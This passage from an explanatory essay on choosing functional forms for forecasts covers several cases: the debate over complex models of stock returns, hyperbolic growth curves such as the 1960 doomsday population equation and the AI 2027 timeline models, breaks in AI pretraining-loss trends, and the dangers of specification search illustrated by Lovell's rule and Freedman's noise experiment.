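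*Virtue of Complexity*, a set of slides by 양 (2025), reviews the theory and how its results depend on this starting point. The theoretical Sharpe ratio falls as complexity rises if the model already contains every relevant signal, but it rises with complexity if the smaller models leave signals out, which proponents consider the realistic case.

They also judge a forecast by the profit from trading on it, which changes the answer because a forecast with a negative R² can still be useful. Suppose the predictable part of returns has a variance of 0.05 and the noise has a variance of 1. A forecast that is always three times the correct size has a mean squared error of 1.20, compared with 1.05 for forecasting the mean, so its R² is negative. But an investor who scales every position by that forecast earns the same Sharpe ratio as one who uses the correct forecast, because tripling the positions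 triples both the average return and the risk.

For the empirical test, Malamud and colleagues forecast the monthly American market return from 1926 to 2020. They began with the previous month's return and 14 standard predictors, such as interest rates and valuation ratios. From these 15 predictors they created up to 12,000 random Fourier features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. A regression on enough such features can approximate a very wide range of curves.

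Every month, they fitted the regression to only the previous 12 months of data. They used ridge regression, which minimizes the average squared error plus z times the sum of squared coefficients, and tried penalties z from 0.001 to 1,000. The forecast determined how much to invest in the market the next month.

Kelly reports that the largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Their alpha, the average return that exposure to the market does not explain, had a t statistic of 2.9. Volatility spiked near 12 features and then fell, as the theory predicts, while average returns kept rising. He and his colleagues found the same rise in Sharpe ratios in international shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. He advises using as many features as a computer can handle, with shrinkage, but building them from plausibly relevant predictors.

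Kelly concludes more broadly that a "small model is preferable only if it is correctly specified". The condition on λ contradicts this for ordinary least squares, since a false restriction can improve forecasts if it is close enough to true. His point is stronger against researchers who choose a straight line by habit, because they could control variance with a ridge penalty instead.

### What the forecast consists of

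Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money in the historical data but disputes that the model learned how to do so. His argument follows from the algebra of the smallest perfect fit. Let r be the list of the last 12 returns, Z the table of features that preceded them, and z the list of current features. The coefficients are Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r, so the forecast is

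zᵀZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

The forecast is a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, and the weights depend only on the predictors. With thousands of random features, the product of two months' feature lists is close to e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between the two months' values of the 15 original predictors. The product is larger when the months are more alike, so returns from months that resemble the present generally get more weight.

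With a century of training data, this would be a sensible way to forecast, because the method could average the returns that followed earlier months with similar interest rates and valuations. But most of the 15 predictors change slowly, so in a 12-month window the months most like the present are usually the most recent. The forecast puts the most weight on the returns from those months. Investing on this forecast is therefore a momentum strategy, which profits if recent gains continue. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months differ from the present and all the weights shrink, so the strategy also invests less in turbulent periods.

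Nagel built a simple imitation with no fitted coefficients, which he calls volatility-timed momentum. It weights the latest monthly return by 12/78, the one before it by 11/78, and so on down to 1/78. It then divides the weighted sum by the average variance of the predictors over the same 12 months.

He then tested both strategies on two kinds of altered data. In one, he added random movements to the actual returns so that gains tended to reverse. In the other, he kept the returns but randomly flipped the signs of each predictor's monthly shocks and rebuilt the predictor from them. This removed much of the information about returns but kept each predictor's persistence and volatility. The table gives information ratios, which are annual alphas divided by the standard deviation of returns that the market does not explain, with t statistics in parentheses.

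| Data | 12,000 features | Volatility-timed momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Actual returns and predictors | 0.26 (2.4) | 0.39 (3.7) |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 (−1.8) | −0.43 (−4.1) |
| Predictors with randomly flipped shocks | 0.23 (2.2) | 0.39 (3.7) |

The large model's positions still followed momentum after momentum had disappeared, and it did almost as well when Nagel removed much of the information from its predictors. Both results are hard to explain if the model was learning from the 12 months of data. On the actual data, controlling for volatility-timed momentum reduced the model's information ratio from 0.26 to 0.10 (t = 0.9). Imitating that strategy therefore accounts for most, but not quite all, of the model's performance.

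Nagel also calculated what a model could learn from 12 observations. He assumed that all the predictors were known and uncorrelated, and used the same signal strength as the original theory. With 12,000 predictors, the highest annual Sharpe ratio this method could achieve was about 0.02. Even with no noise in returns, it was only about 0.1, well below the roughly 0.3 that he treats as the empirical result to explain.

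He still expects a large, properly penalized model to beat an arbitrary small one that omits relevant predictors, if the forecaster has enough data. He notes that in a related application comparing many individual shares, the same method performed much better with 360 months of data than with 12, which suggests that it did learn from the data in that case.

### Nominal and effective complexity

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, a response posted in July and revised in November, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity, which accounts for how much freedom the model actually has.

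A common measure of that freedom is effective degrees of freedom, the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by σ². It equals the number of parameters in ordinary least squares. For ridge regression with an unpenalized intercept, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give it as

1 + Σ dⱼ/(dⱼ + z)

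where the dⱼ are the variances of the centred features along their principal components. A component with d = 1 counts as half a parameter if z = 1 and as a hundredth if z = 99. A model with 1,000 features and an enormous penalty therefore has about one effective parameter, its intercept, while an unpenalized regression on 15 predictors has 16.

This distinction answers the complaint that nobody can estimate 12,000 parameters from 12 months, because the model doesn't estimate them separately. *Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2025) reports Kelly and Malamud's argument that the benefit of more features depends on the strength and structure of the signal. Nagel's calculation is limited here because he assumed uncorrelated predictors, while 12,000 features made from 15 variables overlap heavily. If most of the signal lay in a few strong components, a short sample could reveal more of it than his calculation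 implies.

But the same distinction weakens the case against simple forms. If a large model works because the penalty leaves it with two or three effective parameters, its success does not show that forecasts need thousands of parameters. The penalty and the choice of features restrict the model in place of an equation.

Kelly and Malamud also responded to Nagel's experiments. According to Yang, they argue that changing the returns but not the predictors breaks the connection between the two, so the model could hardly be expected to find one. Nagel replies that last month's return is among the predictors, and that if the model had merely failed to learn, its bets should not have been consistently in the wrong direction.

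They ran their own test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to returns, and the model lost its forecasting power. Nagel points out that these artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its positions in turbulent periods. When he preserved the changes in volatility, the model still performed well. Together, the two tests suggest that adjusting positions to volatility matters more than the other information in the predictors.

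Kelly and Malamud also object that Nagel designed his imitation, volatility-timed momentum, after seeing how the large model behaved, so it summarizes their discovery rather than competing with it. This is a fair objection to using the imitation as evidence that a simple model would have done equally well at the time, but it does not affect Nagel's claim about how the large model's forecast works.

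### Later tests against simple averages

Guo and colleagues avoid this objection by comparing the large model with the average return over the same 12 months, a benchmark that long predates the dispute. They added an intercept to the regression, centred the features, and divided the sample at 1975. The annual Sharpe ratios were:

| Period | Holding the market | Past 12-month average | 12,000 features, z = 1,000 |
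|---|---|---|---|
| 1931–1974 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 1975–2020 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1931–2020 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The returns from the last two strategies had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. After controlling for the market and the past average, the large model had no statistically significant alpha in any period. Without a penalty, its out-of-sample R² was −1% to −2%. When Guo and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the penalty each month, they ended up with the largest one available, a billion, in 48% of months, which in effect reduced the model to its intercept.

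They also replaced the predictors with blocks from other, randomly chosen periods, so that the predictors no longer matched the returns. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real predictors. Elmore and Strauss (2025) likewise found that heavily penalized forecasts from 12-month windows were 97.5% correlated with the past 12-month average return.

Researchers still disagree about the intercept, which Malamud and colleagues left out of the original regressions. 양 reports that Kelly and Malamud left it out because it would let the model pick up the well-known momentum effect, which they wanted to exclude. Guo and colleagues think the omission had the opposite effect. Because the original features were not centred, their coefficients could reproduce the missing average. Without an intercept, centring the features reduced the full-sample Sharpe ratio from 0.46 to 0.12.

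Guo and colleagues' results for the original design are less one-sided. Without centring or an intercept, the model's alpha had a t statistic of 1.8 even after they controlled for the past average. This is not significant at the usual 5% level, but it is not strong evidence that the true alpha is zero.

In a study revised in June 2026, Kilic tried the method on eight currencies against the dollar. He kept the predictors fixed and compared ordinary least squares, a ridge regression on 12,000 random features, and a forecast of no change. With 12 months of data, the ridge regression's mean squared error was up to 97% lower than that of ordinary least squares. But it significantly beat the no-change forecast for only three currencies with one set of predictors and one with the other.

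This shows how much the choice of benchmark can affect a test. Ordinary least squares with a few predictors and 12 observations has very high variance, so a heavily penalized model can easily beat it without predicting anything. The no-change forecast has no parameters to estimate, so it avoids this variance. The large model's average R² across the eight currencies was not positive with any penalty. With longer windows, one trading strategy reached a Sharpe ratio of almost 0.4, but its returns were no longer statistically significant once Kilic added an intercept.

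### How much there is to predict

A poor forecast can mean that an outcome is unpredictable or that the forecaster has too few data to predict it. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to separate the two. For forecasts that are weighted sums of past outcomes, they calculate L, the variance that noise in the training data adds to the forecasts, as a multiple of σ². L depends only on the predictors and the fitting method. If R² is the model's out-of-sample result, measured here against a forecast of zero, then in large samples the true predictable share is at least

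(R² + L)/(1 + L)

If nothing is predictable, a model with L = 0.3 should have an R² of about −0.3, and the lower bound on predictable variation is zero. If its R² is −0.04, it has done better than it would on pure noise, and the bound is 0.26/1.3, or 20%. For American market returns, Chen and colleagues obtained a negative R² but inferred that at least 20% of the variation is predictable in principle.

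With 20% predictability, an investor who knew the true relationship would have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.4 by Nagel's formula, almost three times that of the market. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figure seriously challenges standard theories of asset prices. Their bound also assumes that noise is independent from month to month and always has the same distribution, whereas the volatility of actual returns changes over time.

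Even if the figure is right, a forecaster with the existing data cannot learn from it how to use the hidden predictability. But it does mean that a simple form is not necessarily true just because flexible models fail.

More data normally makes flexible models more accurate, but only if the relationship being estimated stays the same. *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research* (Lommers, El Harzli and Kim, 2021) points out that researchers have only one market history to study, in which institutions change and investors trade away patterns once they learn of them. The past 12-month average helped predict the market before 1975 but not afterwards, so a sample covering both periods would have mixed two different relationships.

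Laguerre shows that such changes favour heavier restrictions. He derives how strong the signal must be for a ridge regression on random features to beat a forecast of zero. The required strength always rises if the relationship changes between fitting and forecasting. If the signal is also weaker in the new period, the distortion in the model's relative error grows with the number of features. By contrast, earlier research found that extra features can help when only the distribution of the predictors changes.

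He found that a flexible model of returns can still beat the zero forecast if the penalty is large enough and the signal is not spread evenly over all directions. A weaker signal calls for a larger penalty. He used this result to choose a minimum penalty for forecasts of the equity premium, allowing for a weaker signal in future. The resulting portfolios did substantially better than a strategy based on short-term reversals.

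## Forecasting beyond the data, where the form decides the answer

Someone who predicts next month's stock return can check the forecast within weeks, and next month will usually resemble some month already in the record. Other forecasts, such as a population's size in sixty years, concern conditions not found in any record. Any well-fitted curve stays close to the observations within the range of the data, but beyond that range only the equation determines where the curve goes. This is why the logistic and Gompertz curves for the milking machine had such different ceilings.

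### Two curves that agree for eighteen months

Suppose one quantity doubles every six months. Another also takes six months to double the first time, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first quantity completes three doublings in 18 months and the second in 16.3 months (6 + 5.4 + 4.86), a difference of less than two months.

After n doublings, the time that the second quantity has taken, in months, is

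6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 60(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This total never exceeds 60, however large n becomes, so the quantity completes infinitely many doublings by month 60. Solving for n and raising 2 to that power gives its size at month t, as a multiple of its starting value:

(1 − t/60)^(−6.58)

The exponent is ln 2 / ln 0.9. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in this way is called hyperbolic. AI forecasters use the broader term "superexponential" for any growth in which the doubling time gets shorter.

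| Month | Doubling every 6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 18 | 8 | 10.4 |
| 24 | 16 | 28.8 |
| 36 | 64 | 415 |
| 48 | 256 | 39,700 |
| 60 | 1,024 | Infinite |

In practice a forecaster has to estimate the doubling time, which brings the curves even closer. An exponential that starts 6% lower and doubles every 5.3 months stays within about 7% of the hyperbolic curve throughout the first 18 months.

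Now suppose the hyperbolic curve is the true one, and the forecaster has a reading for every month from 0 to 18, each typically wrong by about 20%. The forecaster randomly sets some of these readings aside as a holdout, to be used only for testing the fitted curves. The two curves differ by at most 7% at any held-out month, so the noise hides the difference.

The exponential restricts the more general form, in which doublings may shorten, to a constant doubling time. In this example, the truth departs from that restriction by only about 0.8 standard errors. By the condition on λ, the exponential therefore predicts new readings within the 18 months slightly better, on average, than the true form does when the forecaster has to estimate its extra parameter. A 5% test would reject the exponential only about 13% of the time, even though its error at month 60 is infinite.

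Holding out the latest months is a better test, because the curves then have to extrapolate at least a little. But even with noise-free readings, an exponential fitted to the first 12 months would be only about 16% too low at month 18. At month 48 it would be too low by a factor of more than 100.

Estimating how fast the doublings shorten does not help much either, because nineteen readings with 20% noise are compatible with each doubling taking 20% less time than the last, 5% less, or no less at all. The curve reaches infinity at month 30 in the first case, at month 120 in the second, and never in the third.

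### A date for infinite population

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. According to their equation, the human population would become infinite on that date.

They began with the usual equation for a population of size N, dN/dt = aN, where a is growth per person. Biologists often assume that crowding makes a fall as N rises, as in the logistic curve. The three researchers accepted that for fruit flies in milk bottles. But people communicate and cooperate, they argued, so a larger population can develop better technology and protect itself better from its environment. Growth per person should then rise with population:

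a = a₀N^(1/k)

The consequence is easiest to see when k = 1. The equation becomes dN/dt = a₀N², which means that 1/N falls by the same amount, a₀, every year. Anything positive that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and N is then infinite. For any k, the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of infinity. The researchers fitted this by least squares to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, k = 0.990 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a margin of 5.5 years on the date. Three parameters described almost two thousand years of history with a typical error of about 7%. They also calculated that the equation would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the forecast seemed to get better as data accumulated.

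The next table compares the equation's results with United Nations mid-year estimates, in billions. The third column shows the result of constant growth at 1.5% a year, the rate the equation gives for 1960.

| Year | 1960 equation | Constant 1.5% growth | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
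| 2010 | 11.2 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 7.4 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the equation's main fault was that its forecasts were slightly too low. Umpleby's 1987 reply to the paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994, although the published equation's value for that year is within about 1% of the actual population. The equation thus forecast more than thirty years of data that did not exist when it was fitted, and then failed completely.

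The failed assumption was that growth per person rises with population. The equation predicted growth of 3.8% a year in 2000 and 16% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

The argument for the assumption was that more people produce better technology and that better technology makes the population grow faster. The first claim has held up fairly well, and food production has kept pace with population, as the researchers expected. The second stopped being true when families in one country after another began having fewer children. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes this as a break in the cycle between population and technology.

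*End of the world in 2026?* gives another explanation for the model's failure, that it lacked a limit on resources. Its companion piece, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds such a limit and gets a reasonable fit. But birth rates are lowest in rich countries with plenty of food, so scarcity is a poor explanation for the slowdown in population growth. The corrected curve may have roughly the right shape for the wrong reason, which would make its forecasts unreliable too.

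Other versions of the hyperbola also fit. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, moving the date of infinity to about 2100 and setting k to 1.17 gives a reasonably good match. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with the date of infinity in 2030. The 1960 margin of 5.5 years did not account for these alternatives, because it measured only how precisely the data determined t₀ if the equation was right.

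Constant growth of 1.5% a year would have given 7.4 billion people for 2025, only about 10% too low, even though it describes the previous two thousand years much worse than the hyperbola does. The assumption of constant growth was also false. Actual growth was faster than 1.5% until the 1990s and slower afterwards, and the two errors largely cancelled. A good long-range forecast is therefore weak evidence for a form, just as a good fit is.

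Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. The paper ends with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population constant by lowering birth rates. Read as a warning, the equation described what would happen if the feedback continued, without predicting whether the feedback would continue.

### A cubic with no reason behind it

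On 5 May 2020, the White House Council of Economic Advisers tweeted a chart of daily Covid deaths in the United States. Along with the recorded deaths and some academic projections, the chart had a dotted line labelled "cubic fit", which rose and fell with the deaths up to early May and then dropped to about zero by the middle of the month. The Council described its curve-fitting as a way to visualize the data, but many readers took the line as a forecast because it extended past the last recorded death. In mid-May, well over 1,000 people a day were still dying, and the total death toll passed 100,000 before the end of the month.

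A cubic has the form a + bt + ct² + dt³, and none of its terms represents infection, immunity or people's behaviour. Far enough beyond the data, the last term outweighs the others, so the curve falls or rises ever faster, depending on the sign of d. Fitting the cubic to the logarithm of deaths keeps the predictions above zero, but they still eventually drop rapidly towards zero or grow ever faster. Neither version can decline slowly to a low level and stay there, which is one of the most likely courses for an epidemic.

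The population equation lasted over thirty years and the cubic about ten days, in large part because populations change slowly. More usefully, the population equation came with a stated reason that people could check separately from the total. If that reason had held, growth would have risen to 2.4% a year by 1985. It was actually about 1.8%, lower than in the late 1960s. The total was still ahead of the forecast, but anyone who checked the growth rate could have seen that the assumption had failed a decade before the curve did. The cubic gave no reason for the fall in deaths, so people could test it only by comparing its forecasts with later deaths.

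### The AI 2027 curve

Forecasters of AI progress now face the choice between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Many rely on time horizons measured by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon was originally estimated to double every 7 months, but models released in 2024 and 2025 suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply the horizon by about 35 and the faster one by about 1,250. Both figures assume exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, but it may be getting shorter.

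*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over AI research in 2027. One of the models behind it forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best software engineers faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last.

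This is the hyperbolic curve from the earlier example. If the first doubling takes four months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, wherever it starts. Ignoring the model's other components, the waiting time for a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, would be:

| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 44 months | 27 months |
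| One second | 91 months | 36 months |

If the doubling time is constant, a model that starts 3,600 times lower takes almost four years longer. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes nine months longer. The forecast therefore depends much less on METR's measurement of current ability than on the 10% figure, which nobody had measured.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that the superexponential curve had no empirical support and little conceptual justification, and that very different stories about progress fitted the same few data points.

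Lifland, replying for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, conceded that their choice of superexponential function was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally they would have allowed for uncertainty about it. He still found titotal's alternative curve less plausible. He also defended the general idea that successive doublings take less time, arguing that an AI that can do 100 years of work probably needs little extra skill to do 1,000 years of it, whereas going from one day to ten may be hard. If doublings did not get shorter, he wrote, the probability of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be much lower, though still above 10%.

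His argument supports a type of curve but not a rate. It applies best to horizons far beyond anything METR had measured, and does not establish whether doublings should already be shortening at one hour, or by 10% rather than 3%. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, accepted that the curve was unjustified but argued that people who have to make decisions can still use imperfect models. Its author had already tried the model with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, which is a sensible way to use a model whose answer depends on one doubtful assumption.

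### Revisions to the forecast

The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its model. *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

The new model's forecast still depends on functional form. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them, which controls whether the time horizon grows superexponentially, can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and does not use the time horizon in this way.

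The forecasters changed other inputs too. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of new models. He had also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement prompted by an impressive new model. The second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

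Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that disagreement over superexponential growth can lead to "vastly different predictions". To try to get around this, by August they had added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

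This reduces the problem because the target is only about four doublings away, so the shape of the curve affects the forecast less. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people set the uncertain inputs for all three, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasters also still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

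Tests on later data can rule out some forms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, including a straight line, a quadratic and a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the data up to some date and scored its predictions for the next six months. On three of the measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a single straight line did worse than curves that accelerate. Two separate lines described the data best, one for older models and a line two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On the fourth measure, a single straight line was best.

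Two straight lines with a jump between them and a curve that rises toward infinity can both predict the next six months well, but their forecasts for the next five years are very different.

In November 2026, the forecasters moved back towards their original date. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

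This supports the view that progress is accelerating, but it does not show that the 10% was right. The 2025 model had two sources of acceleration: doublings that shorten by themselves as tasks get longer, and research that speeds up because AI does more of it. METR's estimate concerns the second, whereas titotal's objection and Lifland's concession were about the function used for the first. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also investigates why the model had underestimated the speed-up, but reaches no firm conclusion.

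Feedback from AI to AI research has the same structure as the population equation, in which growth per person rises with the number of people. Alexander argues that the old cycle broke when population growth slowed, but that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. As in 1960, whether that condition holds matters more than the predicted date. Forecasters can check it by measuring how much AI is speeding up research, without waiting to see whether total progress follows the curve.

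### A trend that broke

Some forms in AI forecasting have much better support. When developers train a language model on text, they measure its loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. Standard scaling laws relate the loss to C, the amount of computing used in training, through a power law:

loss = E + A/C^α

E is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove. If computing grows by the same factor every year, the loss above E shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last.

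*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, with the date where they meet estimated from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast, whereas the scaling laws suggested a slowdown. Extending the earlier line from February to November would have overestimated the loss by about 0.10, more than four years of progress at the old rate.

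The ratio of 7.1 depends on the form. Two joined lines have four parameters, including the date of the break, and OpenAI published losses for only 13 models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, and that two broad indexes of AI ability show no break at that time. One reason the measures could disagree, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems.

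The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a similar concern from the philosopher Toby Ord and adds that OpenAI admits it has little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. He notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly.

That long flat stretch suggests a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the power law could still be right, because it relates loss to computing power, while the forecast of a steady slowdown also assumes that computing power grows steadily.

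If gw is right, the steep line is a temporary catch-up, and the loss should soon fall more slowly again. If AI is speeding up the research, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it has since February. After one year, the loss would be 0.13 lower if it kept falling at 0.156 per year than if it returned to 0.022, and that gap is larger than the whole decline from 2022 to early 2026.

Anthropic's data help a little in testing gw's catch-up explanation. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, so the company had less catching up to do, and if gw is right, its loss should show a weaker break than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The weaker break fits gw's explanation, but since Anthropic seems to show a break at all, catching up may not fully explain the faster fall.

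## How searching through forms produces a false fit

Epoch AI tried eight curves on each measure of AI ability and reported how all of them did. A forecaster who tries eight curves and reports only the best one gives readers much weaker evidence, even if the best curve has the same equation in both cases. Economists use the term "specification search" for trying several variables or functional forms on the same data and keeping the one that does best.

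When a researcher tries many functional forms and keeps the one that fits best, that form usually fits well partly because it happens to match the noise in that sample. The same is true of the parameters that least squares picks.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose gas demand depends linearly on temperature alone, and the supplier tests 20 further terms that have no effect, such as humidity, the phase of the moon and the square of temperature. Each test at the 5% significance level has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find no effect is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so the supplier has a 64% chance of finding at least one false effect.

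Searching through forms also fits more noise than you would expect from the number of parameters in the final equation. Let z be a useless term's estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Adding the term lowers the sum of squared gaps between the curve and the data by σ²z², and raises the curve's total squared error against the truth by the same amount. For a term chosen in advance, z² averages 1, which gives the usual error of σ²/n per parameter. If a supplier tries many useless terms and keeps the one that fits best, z² is the largest of many values, so it averages more than 1.

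| Useless terms tried | Chance of at least one false success at 5% | Median of the largest t statistic, ignoring sign | Average noise fitted, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 20 | 64% | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3.4 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 5.0 | 25 |

These figures assume independent tests and normal noise with a known variance. If the candidates overlap, as different functions of the same temperature do, the figures are upper limits.

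With forty days and σ² = 1, keeping the best of 20 useless terms can raise the supplier's error on new days by as much as 0.12, while lowering the in-sample error by the same amount. The rule σ²p/n gives only 0.025 for the extra term. The eight extra coefficients of the ninth-degree polynomial added 0.20, so a search that ends with a three-parameter equation can add more than half as much error.

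The amount of noise fitted grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of terms tried. Going from 20 candidate terms to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about 2.4. A short search is therefore a moderate problem, and someone who knows how many terms were tried can allow for it.

In 1983, the economist Michael Lovell proposed a rule for doing so. If a researcher keeps the best k of c candidates and claims significance at level α̂, the true level is about

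α = 1 − (1 − α̂)^(c/k)

At a claimed level of 5%, the rule gives a true level of 64% for the best of 20 candidates, as before, and 40% for the best two of 20. When the claimed level α̂ is small, the true level is approximately α̂ multiplied by c/k. To reach a true level of 5% with the best of 20, the supplier would need a claimed level of about 0.26%, or a t statistic of about 3.0 instead of 1.96.

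The rule treats the candidates as independent, and readers can apply it only if they know c. They seldom do, partly because many people may have searched the same data. Stock market researchers all use the same price history, and *Dangers of Data-Driven Inference* lists more than a dozen papers that reported unusual returns in certain days of the week, weeks of the month or months of the year. Testing five weekdays and twelve months takes 17 tests, which would produce at least one false anomaly 58% of the time if they were independent. The correct c would also count the tests that other researchers ran and never published.

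### Freedman's experiment

In 1983, the statistician David Freedman showed that a model of pure noise can look convincing. *Freedman's paradox* (Alexej, 2017) describes the practice he was examining, in which researchers select variables with one analysis and then fit a second model to the same data using only those variables.

Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and regressed it on the other 50. He then reran the regression with only the variables that were significant at the 25% level, a loose standard meant to screen out the obviously useless ones.

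| | All 50 variables | The 15 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (R²) | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| p-value for the whole equation | 0.53 | 0.0005 |
| Variables significant at 25% | 15 | 14 |
| Variables significant at 5% | 1 | 6 |

The first regression's R² of 0.50 is what chance would produce, because R² averages about k/n with k noise variables and n observations, as *Random thoughts on econometric models with (pure) random features* demonstrates by simulation. The overall test accounts for all 50 variables and correctly detects no significant relationship.

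The second regression uses the same data, but its test accounts for only 15 variables. Fifteen noise variables chosen in advance would explain about 15% of the variance. These 15 explain 36% because Freedman chose them for their correlation with the outcome in this sample. A reader who saw only the second regression could not tell that the variables had been chosen this way.

A search through fewer candidates can also produce a false fit. *P values and the search for significance* (2017) describes 1,000 simulations with ten noise variables. A test of all ten together found a false relationship 5% of the time. A stepwise search, which repeatedly adds the variable that most improves the fit and stops when no remaining variable improves it enough, kept at least one variable in 82.8% of the simulations. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would find at least one false relationship only 40%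 of the time, so the search must have used a looser standard for adding variables.

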